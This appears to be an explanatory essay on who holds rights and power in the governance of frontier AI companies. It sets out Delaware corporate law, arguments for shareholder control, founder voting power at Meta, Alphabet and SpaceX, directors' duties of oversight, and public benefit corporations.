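# Who should be represented in the governance of frontier AI companies

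## Who has a claim on an AI company, and what can representation mean?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A lab's choices about what to build, when to release it and which precautions to pay for affect its owners and staff, as well as many people who have never dealt with it. Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who makes these choices and whose interests they must serve. American companies mostly answer to their shareholders. Critics want companies to represent other stakeholders too. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests a company's decisions materially affect, whether or not they own shares. Representation can range from directors considering stakeholders' interests to stakeholders having a vote, and different stakeholders have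 very different things at stake.

### How authority runs through a company

A company, or corporation, is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and owe money in its own name. In Delaware, the US state whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, founders create a corporation by filing a charter (formally, a certificate of incorporation) with the state. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, the charter sets the number and kinds of shares the company can issue and the company's purpose, which may be as broad as any lawful activity.

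People who buy those shares become shareholders. A creditor is anyone the company owes money, such as a bank that gave it a loan or a supplier waiting for payment. Creditors have a fixed claim, while shareholders are residual claimants, meaning they get whatever remains after the company has met its fixed obligations. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts themselves.

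Shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the chief executive and other officers, who hire everybody else. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter makes the board, not the shareholders, responsible for managing the business. Directors must be human beings but need not own shares. The shareholders' main power is to replace the directors, either at the yearly election or, in most companies, by majority vote at any time. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care, to the corporation and its shareholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law.

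Voting rules can determine whether minority shareholders get a seat on the board. By default, under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win. In a company with 100 shares and five board seats, someone with 51 shares can therefore fill all five. A charter can instead provide for cumulative voting, which gives each shareholder votes equal to their shares times the number of seats and lets them put all those votes on one candidate. A holder of 17 shares then has 85 votes and is sure of one seat, because the other 83 shares carry 415 votes, enough to give five candidates only 83 each.

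A charter can also create several share classes with different rights. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows shares with full, limited or no voting rights, and a class's voting rights can depend on events outside the company. One class may elect particular directors. Founders can use such classes to keep control after selling most of their company's economic value, and Anthropic used one to let an independent trust elect some of its directors.

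### What each party stands to gain or lose

Founders usually hold shares and top jobs, and have strong personal ambitions for the technology. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter written before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, finds a mixture of public-spirited and profit-seeking aims at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside investors have clearer motives. Venture capital funds typically buy preferred stock, which pays out before common stock if the company is sold or dissolved. They spread their money over many start-ups, hoping that one or two will succeed enormously, so they have reason to favour risky strategies.

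Business partners that supply computing power often have several roles. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and also sold it cloud services, and observers believe that much of the investment took the form of cloud credits. Such a partner profits from a lab's growth through both sales and the value of its stake. A lender gains nothing extra if the lab does very well, but can lose the whole loan if it fails. This makes lenders cautious about the lab's solvency, but gives them no reason to care about damage the lab will never have to pay for.

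Employees have wages and careers at stake, and at AI labs many of them also hold equity. In February 2024, OpenAI staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The Harvard chapter's argument depends on this equity, because an employee with a large stake has much the same appetite for risk as an investor, while one on salary alone wants a stable employer.

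Users gain a useful product and risk errors, loss of privacy, higher prices or the sudden withdrawal of something they depend on. People who do not use AI can still lose a job to a system their employer bought, or be defrauded by someone using it. They may also benefit, for instance from a new medicine. Future people will live with the results but cannot voice their interests now. If the warnings about losing control of very capable AI are right, they have more at stake than anyone.

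These are roles rather than separate groups of people. The same engineer may be an employee, a shareholder, a user and a parent.

### Seven forms of representation

A party might have any of the following, alone or in combination.

- Directors may consider its interests. In an ordinary company they have wide room to do so, because courts will seldom second-guess an informed, good-faith decision. The party has no complaint if they decide not to bother.
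- Directors must consider its interests. Shareholders have this through fiduciary duty. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted, the board must also balance in the interests of people whom the company materially affects, under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024).
- It has a vote for directors.
- It has a veto. Some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's. A charter can raise the bar further: if a decision requires two thirds of the votes, anyone with more than a third can block it. Lenders commonly get vetoes by contract, such as a promise that the company will not borrow more without their agreement. A veto can stop a model's release but cannot order a safety test.
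- It has a right to information. A Delaware shareholder can inspect company records after a sworn written demand, made in good faith for a purpose reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. The records open to inspection are mostly those of the board, such as its minutes and the materials it received. A safety evaluation that never reached the directors would generally fall outside the list, and to get it a shareholder would need to show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the document was essential.
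- It has standing to sue, meaning the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. The important case is the derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors, and any money recovered goes to the company. One share is enough, as the open casebook H2O's *DGCL § 327* explains, provided that the plaintiff already held it at the time of the wrong.
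- It has a share of the proceeds. Even for shareholders this is weaker than it sounds, since directors "may" declare dividends and generally need not. Outsiders can acquire a share, too: a board can issue stock in exchange for any benefit to the corporation, which leaves room for engineering work and computing power as well as cash.

Even in an ordinary company, someone can have one of these without the others. Troy Corporation was a privately held Delaware company with three series of common stock, one of which carried the right to elect four directors. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director bring a derivative suit on Troy's behalf, reasoning that shareholders could already do so. A Troy director could therefore vote on every board decision and inspect the company's records, but could not sue in its name. The owner of a single share could sue, even though they had almost no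 chance of influencing who sat on the board.

Suppose Troy had also borrowed from a bank, employed a machinist and run a plant upstream of somebody's well. The bank would be owed a fixed repayment and might have a veto over new loans, but it would have no vote unless the charter granted one, which Delaware allows. The machinist would have a wage and whatever consideration the directors chose to give. The well's owner could sue if the plant poisoned the well, but not over how the directors ran the company. If Troy had become a public benefit corporation, its board would have had to weigh the well owner's interests. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the public benefit form gives stakeholders no right to sue, so the owner still could not have gone to court over how the board weighed those interests.

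### Who can rely on a contract

Defenders of shareholder control answer most of these claims by arguing that people other than shareholders have other protections and so do not need a place in governance. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns companies that adopt AI rather than those that build it, sets out the strict version of this view, in which employees' interests are a matter for contracts and regulation, not directors' duties.

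But contracts are incomplete, because no one can specify what each side must do in every situation. Some situations are unforeseeable, others are hard to describe in terms a court could check, and negotiating over all of them would cost more than the deal is worth. Management decides whatever the contract doesn't cover. For example, an engineer might join a lab because it promises to release models cautiously. Her contract can fix her salary, her notice period and the date on which her shares become hers. A clause requiring the lab to release models "only when safe" would do her little good, because she and the company may disagree about what is safe and a court has no settled standard to apply. Similarly, the contract of a worker hired before AI agents existed contains nothing about being replaced by one. According to the same article, replacement by an AI tool is not in itself a ground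 for unfair dismissal if the selection for redundancy is fair.

How much this matters depends on what a party can do when its contract no longer protects it. A bank can demand collateral, lend for short periods and renegotiate when the company breaks a term. A computing supplier can threaten to stop supplying. Staff can threaten to leave en masse, as OpenAI's did in November 2023 after the board of the nonprofit that then controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered them all jobs, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote for that board, but the staff's ability to leave mattered more than the board's formal authority. The Harvard chapter takes the episode as a sign that people with scarce skills or resources and a stake in the profits can push a lab towards profit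 harder than ordinary shareholders could. Its account of their motives is admittedly speculative, and the staff may simply have thought the board was wrong.

Users have much less of this. They accept standard terms they cannot negotiate, and their only threat is to switch to a rival. That gives a lab reason to keep prices down and quality up, but little reason to prevent harms that users cannot see.

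Contracts don't protect people who never deal with the company, and other people's contracts can leave them worse off. A lab and a customer may both gain from a cheaper model with weaker safeguards, while a victim of fraud committed with it bears the loss. Regulation can prevent some of this harm, and a lawsuit can compensate for some of it afterwards if the victim can trace its source and the company can pay. Future people cannot bargain, sue or vote, so someone else will always have to act for them.

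The table describes an ordinary Delaware corporation and treats each role separately, so an employee who owns shares belongs in two rows. "Standing" means the right to sue over how the directors run the company, not over one's own injury or broken contract.

| Party | May be considered | Must be considered | Vote for directors | Veto | Information | Standing | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
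| Founders, as shareholders | Yes | Yes | Yes, depending on share class | On some major transactions | Yes, for a proper purpose | Yes | Residual |
| Outside investors | Yes | Yes | Yes, depending on share class | On some major transactions; more by charter or contract | Yes, for a proper purpose | Yes | Residual, with preferred stock first |
| Computing suppliers | Yes | No | No | By contract | By contract | No | Price of the service |
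| Lenders | Yes | No | Only if the charter grants it | By contract | By contract or charter | Not while the company is solvent | Fixed repayment and interest |
| Employees | Yes | No | No | No | What the job reveals | No | Wages |
| Users | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| Affected people who use nothing | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| Future people | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | None |

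### Benefiting and deciding

Many of the entries in the shareholder rows are defaults that a charter can change. The Delaware Code even allows a charter to give bondholders votes and to remove shareholders' votes on almost every matter. The law does not require ownership and control to go together, though they usually do.

That matters because the seven forms serve different purposes. Parties benefit from a company by being considered or sharing in the proceeds, and they help decide what it does through votes and vetoes. Information and standing help them protect their benefits or their power to decide. One party can hold that power while another benefits, as when a guardian manages a child's money. The foundation that oversees OpenAI and the trust that elects directors at Anthropic are both supposed to act for humanity, although humanity did not choose either of them.

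Anyone who proposes to represent a party in a lab's governance has two separate questions to answer: who should benefit from the company's decisions, and who should make them? The questions are separate because a party that both profits and decides has reason to take risks that fall on others, and some of those with the most at stake cannot take part in any decision. There is still a fair case for letting those who benefit decide, since people tend to look after their own interests better than a guardian would, and a guardian may grow careless or side against them.

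## Why do shareholders usually hold the votes?

In most companies, the people who receive the profits also elect the board. The best-known argument for this comes from the American legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, in *Voting in Corporate Law* (1983) and their book *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). They argued that the people who gain from good decisions and lose from bad ones should have the power to decide whatever contracts leave open.

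### The residual-claimant argument

Suppose a company takes in $150 million a year and owes $100 million of it in wages, interest and suppliers' bills, leaving $50 million for the shareholders. If the managers find a way to bring in another $10 million, the workers, the bank and the suppliers still get the same $100 million, and the shareholders get the whole gain. If the managers waste $10 million, the shareholders lose it. A bank with the votes would turn down risks worth taking, because it could lose money if they failed but wouldn't share the gains if they succeeded. Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that this argument for giving shareholders the votes weakens as a company nears insolvency, when its creditors start to bear the losses.

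The same reasoning supports giving each share one vote. Someone with 60% of the votes but only 10% of the shares bears just ten cents of every dollar the company wastes, so he may profit from decisions that make the company poorer.

The economist Milton Friedman reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in his 1970 New York Times essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that an executive works for the owners. An executive who spends the company's money on a social cause, beyond what the law requires, is in effect taxing the owners and choosing how to spend the tax, though nobody elected him to do either. Owners who care about the cause can donate their own money. Friedman also said companies had to stay within "the rules of the game", which ruled out deception and fraud.

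*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* traces the strict view of employees' interests to the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman. In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), they argued that contracts and regulation protect parties other than shareholders better than a role in governance would, not that only shareholders matter. A law against dumping waste, for instance, probably does more for a river than one sympathetic director could. Hansmann and Kraakman also wanted strong legal protection for small shareholders against controlling ones.

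Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Contracts leave many decisions open, so somebody must have the power to make them.
2. Shareholders gain or lose most from those decisions, because everyone else's claim is fixed.
3. Shareholders will therefore choose whatever makes the company most valuable.
4. Harm to anyone else already counts as a cost to the company, because contracts put a price on it, courts award damages for it or regulators forbid it.
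5. So the choice that is best for shareholders is also best overall.

Step 4 is the premise to watch. Without it, step 3 can be perfectly true and step 5 false.

### Are the harms of frontier AI priced or regulated?

A lab might be able to spend $10 million on a safety test that would prevent, on average, $50 million of damage to strangers. If the lab always had to pay for the damage, its shareholders would want the test. If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, the lab's expected bill would be $5 million, and the shareholders would do better without the test. Skipping it would leave society $40 million worse off, even though the shareholders had voted as the theory predicts.

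How often a lab has to pay for harm depends on the kind of harm. If an AI agent deletes a business's data, the business has a contract and can switch to another provider. A publisher may be able to find out which lab copied its books, and it can afford lawyers. Someone defrauded with a cloned voice may never learn which company's model produced it. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the lab owns, and limited liability would protect its shareholders from having to pay the rest.

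Regulation can cover harms that lawsuits miss, but regulators have to understand a danger early enough to forbid it. Whitehead argues in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that regulators were already struggling to keep up when Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in spring 2026. So step 4 looks roughly right for paying customers but poor for strangers, and it is worst for the largest risks.

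This doesn't prove that shareholders should lose their votes. Hansmann and Kraakman could fairly reply that governments should fix the liability rules and leave boards alone, which might well be easier. But until governments do, nobody can assume that a lab run for its shareholders is also run for the general good. Friedman's complaint about taxation also applies in the other direction, since a lab that saves money by exposing strangers to danger without their consent is in effect taxing them.

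### Shareholders who want more than profit

Some critics would keep shareholders in charge but question whether they want only profit. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales pointed out that shareholders have consciences and also live with pollution. They argued that companies should serve all of their shareholders' preferences, including those that cost money.

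Friedman argued that shareholders could take the profits and donate them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts Hart and Zingales's reply that undoing a harm often costs more than not causing it. For example, it is cheaper not to burn coal than to remove the pollution from the air afterwards. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is a starker case because anyone can then copy them and no donation can get them back.

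Companies with decent shareholders can still behave badly, and Hart and Zingales partly blamed takeovers. Suppose an investor owns 100 shares worth $100 each, and a bidder who plans to raise profits by cutting safety offers $110 a share. Selling would gain the investor $1,000. He would gladly give up $5,000 to prevent the harm if the choice were his alone. But if his shares have a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, holding out is worth only 50 cents to him, so he sells. Thousands of investors like him can hand the company to someone they all disapprove of. Boards that fear such bids cut safety before one arrives, a process Hart and Zingales called amoral drift.

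Voting on a policy avoids much of this problem. The investor's vote is just as unlikely to matter, but he loses nothing by following his conscience, because he gets the same share price however he votes. Hart and Zingales therefore favoured letting shareholders vote on broad company policy.

Shareholders who care only about money can also have a reason to want a lab to be careful. An index fund owns part of every large listed company, including many that a lab might harm. Madison Condon, a law professor, made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), and it carries over to AI. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company. A lab earns an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early, and criminals use the model to cause $3 billion of losses at other listed companies. The fund gains $50 million on the lab and loses $150 million elsewhere, so it should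 want the lab to wait, while an investor with all his money in the lab should prefer the early release.

This gives diversified owners a reason to care about cyberattacks, financial crises and catastrophes, but not about losses that never reach a listed company, such as a pensioner's stolen savings. It may worsen their incentives on jobs, because when a company replaces its staff with AI, the lost wages can become higher profits elsewhere in the fund's portfolio. Both replies to Friedman also depend on ordinary investors and funds having the votes to get what they want.

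### Who votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Outside shareholders don't hold most of the votes at three of the largest listed AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of the votes at Meta at the time of its 2026 annual meeting, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. Glass Lewis puts his stake in the company's economic value below 20%. The difference comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Based on the share counts Meta (2026) filed after the meeting, Class B made up about 16% of the shares present and 66% of the votes.

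Alphabet, which owns Google, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes in April 2026, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder, had 2.5%. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so their stake in the company can grow without giving them any votes.

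Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014, and the lab's leaders then spent years seeking an independent legal structure. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that they had considered structures used by nonprofit groups because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year and merged the lab with its own AI research group in 2023. DeepMind's staff had scarce skills and a stated mission, but Google could refuse them independence because it owned the company.

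Elon Musk's control of SpaceX is stronger still. SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and first sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the sale at about 82%. (Many press reports give 85%, which was his share before the sale.) He owns just under half of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Musk's public endorsement of SpaceX-Tesla deal may throw a wrench in talks* (2026). Class B shareholders elect 51% of the board on their own, and only they can dismiss Musk as chief executive or chairman. He holds most of the Class B shares, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

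Some of Musk's votes come from shares he hasn't yet earned. According to Ervine (2026), *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal*, Musk can already vote 1.3 billion restricted shares, but he will keep most of them only under conditions that include a million people living on Mars.

There is a case for founder control. Whitehead, who is mostly critical of it, concedes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper. Hart and Zingales list shares with unequal votes among the ways a well-meaning founder could resist amoral drift, though the same shares protect a reckless founder equally well.

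The common reply that investors knew the terms and bought anyway is fair for those who chose the stock, but less convincing for people who own it through an index fund. Whitehead explains that a new Nasdaq rule can bring a large company into the exchange's main index after 15 trading days, and the funds that track the index then have to buy it.

### SpaceX's move to Texas

Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware court struck down his Tesla pay package, a ruling that a higher court later reversed. The move matters mainly for derivative suits. In Delaware, a shareholder needs only one share to bring one. Texas lets a listed company require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before they can sue this way, and SpaceX chose the maximum, a stake it valued at about $53 billion at the offering price.

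Shareholders can pool their holdings to sue, but it would take several very large funds to reach the required amount of stock. Fortune (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that only Musk would probably own enough. Anyone who sued would have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, and even gross carelessness would not be enough.

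SpaceX also requires shareholders to bring nearly all disputes in the Texas Business Court and to sue individually. Few people who have lost $2,000 will pay a lawyer to recover it alone. It isn't clear that courts will uphold all of these rules. A federal judge has upheld a similar 3% rule at another Texas company. The ban on class actions is more doubtful, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*, because Supreme Court precedent supports such bans in arbitration, while SpaceX's also covers ordinary litigation.

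The possible merger of SpaceX and Tesla, which Musk confirmed in October 2026 was under consideration, shows what shareholders stand to lose. Musk runs both companies, and a price that favors one company's shareholders will hurt the other's. Barclays estimates that he could end up with 37% of the combined company and 56% of its votes, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, another company in which Musk had a large stake, led to years of shareholder litigation. Musk won, but Tesla's other directors settled for $60 million. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told The Korea Times that Tesla's later move to Texas makes the result of a new challenge harder to predict.

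### How shareholders vote on AI

Hart and Zingales hoped that shareholders would vote with their consciences, and shareholder proposals partly test whether they do. A proposal is usually a request that the board can ignore even if it passes. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have all faced proposals on AI in each of the past three years. Average support was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Support may have fallen partly because there were more proposals and they were weaker. The number of AI proposals reached double figures for the first time in 2026.

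Founders' votes lower these results, and Alphabet does not publish separate totals for each share class. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* therefore estimates the outside vote by assuming that all Class B holders voted with the board and removing their votes. If some abstained or voted against the board, outside support was lower than the estimate, so the right-hand column below shows upper limits.

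| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official support | Most that holders outside Class B can have given |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |

Alphabet's founders blocked a change to voting rights that most other votes supported. Excluding only Page's and Brin's votes, and assuming both opposed the change, about 79% of the remaining votes favoured it. Glass Lewis found that most independent shareholders at Meta wanted the same change. Meta does not publish results by share class, so these shareholders have to estimate how much support they have. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged them to back a proposal that the company publish those results.

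The AI proposals, by contrast, would have failed even without the founders' votes. At Amazon, where all shares carry equal votes, the most popular AI proposal got 18.4% of the vote. It was for a report on whether data centres would stop the company meeting its emissions targets.

These votes are weak evidence that investors don't care about AI risk. Glass Lewis thinks investors were reluctant to overrule a board without a clearly identified problem and a sensible remedy, and some may have felt that audit committees already had too much to do. Proposals can also influence a company without passing. Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal, though nobody outside the company knows whether shareholder pressure prompted it.

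SpaceX's shareholders will rarely get a proposal to a vote, because they must have held 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and must canvass the holders of 67% of the votes. The church pension plan that filed Alphabet's audit committee proposal would have little hope of meeting either requirement.

### Would stronger shareholders protect anyone else?

The residual-claimant argument for shareholder votes cannot justify the arrangements at all three companies, because by that argument public shareholders are under-represented. At Meta and Alphabet, investors other than the founders own more than 80% of the economic value but cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII 2026) told SpaceX that people buying its public shares would have "little or no voice". A founder with 60% of the votes and less than a fifth of the shares is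 the kind of case Easterbrook and Fischel warned about.

Giving every share an equal vote would help people outside the companies less than they might hope. Without founder control, Alphabet's investors would probably still have rejected every AI proposal on its ballot, and most of them have the same financial reason as the founders to spend less on precautions that protect only outsiders. A founder whose control is secure can even choose caution that impatient investors would punish.

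Under founder control, outsiders lose the chance that somebody else will step in. Large diversified funds would have reason to remove a chief executive whose recklessness threatened their other investments, but at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX they can't. Equal voting is therefore worth having, but it would do little for people whose losses don't affect share prices.

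## How far may directors put other interests ahead of profit?

Shareholders choose the directors, but the directors make the decisions, and courts give them wide discretion. A board can usually protect people who own no shares if it can connect that protection, even fairly loosely, to the company's long-term interest.

### The business judgment rule

The business judgment rule is the presumption that courts will not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. A shareholder who sues must show that one of those conditions was not met before a judge will consider whether the decision was good. In Delaware, showing that a decision was uninformed requires proving gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. The usual reasons for this deference are that judges don't run businesses, failed decisions look more foolish in hindsight, and directors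 who were personally liable for every failure would avoid risk altogether.

The 1968 Illinois case *Shlensky v. Wrigley* shows how much leeway courts can give directors. Philip Wrigley, who ran the Chicago Cubs, refused to install lights for night games, and a shareholder sued, claiming that this was costing the team money. Wrigley reportedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would spoil the neighbourhood. The judges dismissed the case and offered a business reason of their own, that a declining neighbourhood might reduce the value of the ballpark.

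### Where the freedom stops

Henry Ford was less successful in *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). His company held more than $50 million in cash when he stopped paying special dividends. He said that shareholders had made enough and that he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company and were building a rival one, sued. Michigan's highest court let Ford go ahead with his new factory, reasoning that judges are not business experts. He lost only on the dividend, where he had more or less disclaimed his shareholders' interests, and the court ordered the company to pay about $19 million.

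The second limit applies when a company is for sale. In *Revlon* (1986), the directors of a cosmetics company favoured one bidder partly because it promised to support the price of notes, a form of debt, that Revlon had given its shareholders in exchange for some of their shares. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale for cash or a break-up is inevitable, the board must get shareholders the best price. Revlon's noteholders had to rely on their contract because the company was solvent; creditors are better placed once a company is insolvent. In such a sale, an ordinary company's board therefore cannot accept $90 a share from a careful buyer when a reckless one is offering $100.

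The best-known modern case from the Delaware Courts is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). eBay had bought 28.4% of craigslist, the classified-advertising site, whose other two shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, kept most of its listings free. When eBay started a competing site, the two men took three steps against it:

- They staggered the board's elections, so that eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director.
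- They issued new shares that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, just under the 25% that guarantees one of three seats under cumulative voting.
- They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that threatens to dilute anyone who buys too many shares. In practice it stopped eBay from selling its stake as a single block.

According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the court cancelled the share issue and the poison pill but allowed the staggered board. Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. The judge said he admired their wish to serve communities, but they had accepted eBay's money and had not seriously tried to prove that the culture would ever benefit shareholders. He would not have questioned a rational judgment that higher wages or a charitable gift would eventually pay off,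 but he would not accept a policy that openly gave up on shareholder value.

The craigslist case does not forbid every sacrifice of profit, though people sometimes read it that way. The court was reviewing a takeover defence, which Delaware judges examine more strictly than ordinary business decisions, and it did not order craigslist to start charging for its listings.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab that is an ordinary Delaware corporation has a model that would earn $400 million in its first three months. Its testers find that the model would help moderately skilled criminals break into hospital networks. Fixing this will take three months, and the board votes to delay the release until then.

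To be safe from suit, the board should record:

- what the directors read and whom they questioned
- what the delay would cost
- which alternatives they considered, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers
- that no director who voted had a stake in a rival
- why waiting is good for the company.

The last item might include lawsuits, cancelled contracts or the loss of staff who joined because the lab was cautious. If the directors think early release carries a 5% chance of an attack that would cost the company $10 billion, the expected loss is $500 million and waiting is more profitable. They don't have to be right about the 5%, as long as they reached it rationally and in good faith.

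Directors would probably lose in court if they said that early release would be better for shareholders, even in the long run, but that the safety of strangers matters more. That could easily be their real reason. If victims could make the company pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss would fall to $50 million, and waiting would cost shareholders $350 million. Directors who work this out and wait anyway are close to Henry Ford's position. A board is safer if it writes vaguely about the company's reputation, so directors have little reason to do the calculation. A board that stated its real reason might still win, since a product launch isn't a takeover defence, but its lawyers would not want that reason in the minutes.

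The same rule would protect a board that read the same report and released the model the next day. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that safety-minded managers have significant leeway, but that legal and other norms still encourage them to focus on profit.

### When ignoring a danger is a breach

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires them to pay at least some attention to dangers. The duty comes from William Allen's 1996 Delaware opinion in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a case about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly broken federal and state law. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors act in bad faith if they completely fail to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then consciously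 fail to monitor it.

The most useful precedent for a lab is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a shareholder's lawsuit over the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died in 2015 after eating Blue Bell products contaminated with listeria. According to the complaint, the company's tests had found the bacteria ten times in 2014, yet the board's minutes for that year mention sanitation only once, to note that an outside audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to bring it safety reports. Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) let the case proceed, deciding only that the allegations, if true, were enough for a lawsuit. He wrote that directors had to "try" to put in place a reasonable system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks, and that obeying the food regulator's routine rules did not show that the board had done so.

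The requirement that directors try to oversee their company is easy to meet. The bank in *Stone* paid $50 million in fines, but its directors were not held liable because they had set up a compliance programme. Boeing's board faced two oversight suits. The first survived a motion to dismiss and ended in 2021 in one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a commentary for corporate lawyers. The second came after a plane lost a door plug in mid-flight in January 2024, and shareholders alleged that the board had ignored dozens of red flags. The court dismissed that suit in August 2026 because the directors had built robust reporting systems and used their judgment about the information they received, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

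Some claims still survive a motion to dismiss. One against the leaders of Teligent, a drug maker, did in September 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on Columbia Law School's blog, thinks it may have been the first such trial for directors of a public company in Delaware.

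No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. The older cases suggest how three lab boards might fare:

- The first never asks for the results of dangerous-capability tests, and managers keep them to themselves. It looks a lot like Blue Bell's board, because safety is as central to a frontier lab as clean ice cream is to a creamery.
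- The second reads the results, questions the testers and approves a release that turns out badly. It looks like Boeing's in 2026 and would probably win.
- The third knows that a release would break the law and approves it because the fine would be smaller than the profit. It would probably lose, because Delaware directors may not knowingly break the law to make money.

The oversight duty is much harder to apply to a danger that no law forbids. Strine wrote about compliance, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging business risks, as when Citigroup lost billions on subprime mortgages. New safety laws can therefore strengthen the oversight duty without mentioning it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a board that ignores breaches of its own framework may now be ignoring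 breaches of the law. AI systems also often work as black boxes, which complicates monitoring inside the company, as Bongiorno and colleagues point out. It may therefore also be hard to establish what a board could have known.

The duty also protects the company rather than the people it harms. The Blue Bell plaintiff was a shareholder who sued over the outbreak's cost to the business, and any damages would have gone to Blue Bell. The families of the people who died had to bring their own claims.

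### What a public benefit corporation changes

The public benefit corporation, the form used by both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets directors justify a decision by its benefit to people other than shareholders, which Newmark and Buckmaster could not do. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which can be a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders. The company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those its conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Section 365(a) makes this balancing the board's job. Neither section sets how much weight each interest should get.

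Section 365(b) strongly protects directors who balance profit against other interests. A decision satisfies their duties to shareholders and the company if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the earlier example, the board could record that waiting would cost shareholders $350 million and that the safety of hospitals was worth that loss. It could probably also sell the company to a careful buyer for less than a reckless one had offered.

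But section 365(b) also provides that directors do not owe a person a duty just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. So a charter can name humanity as the beneficiary, yet people outside the company still cannot go to court to challenge the balance directors strike, just as the well owner downstream of Troy's plant could not.

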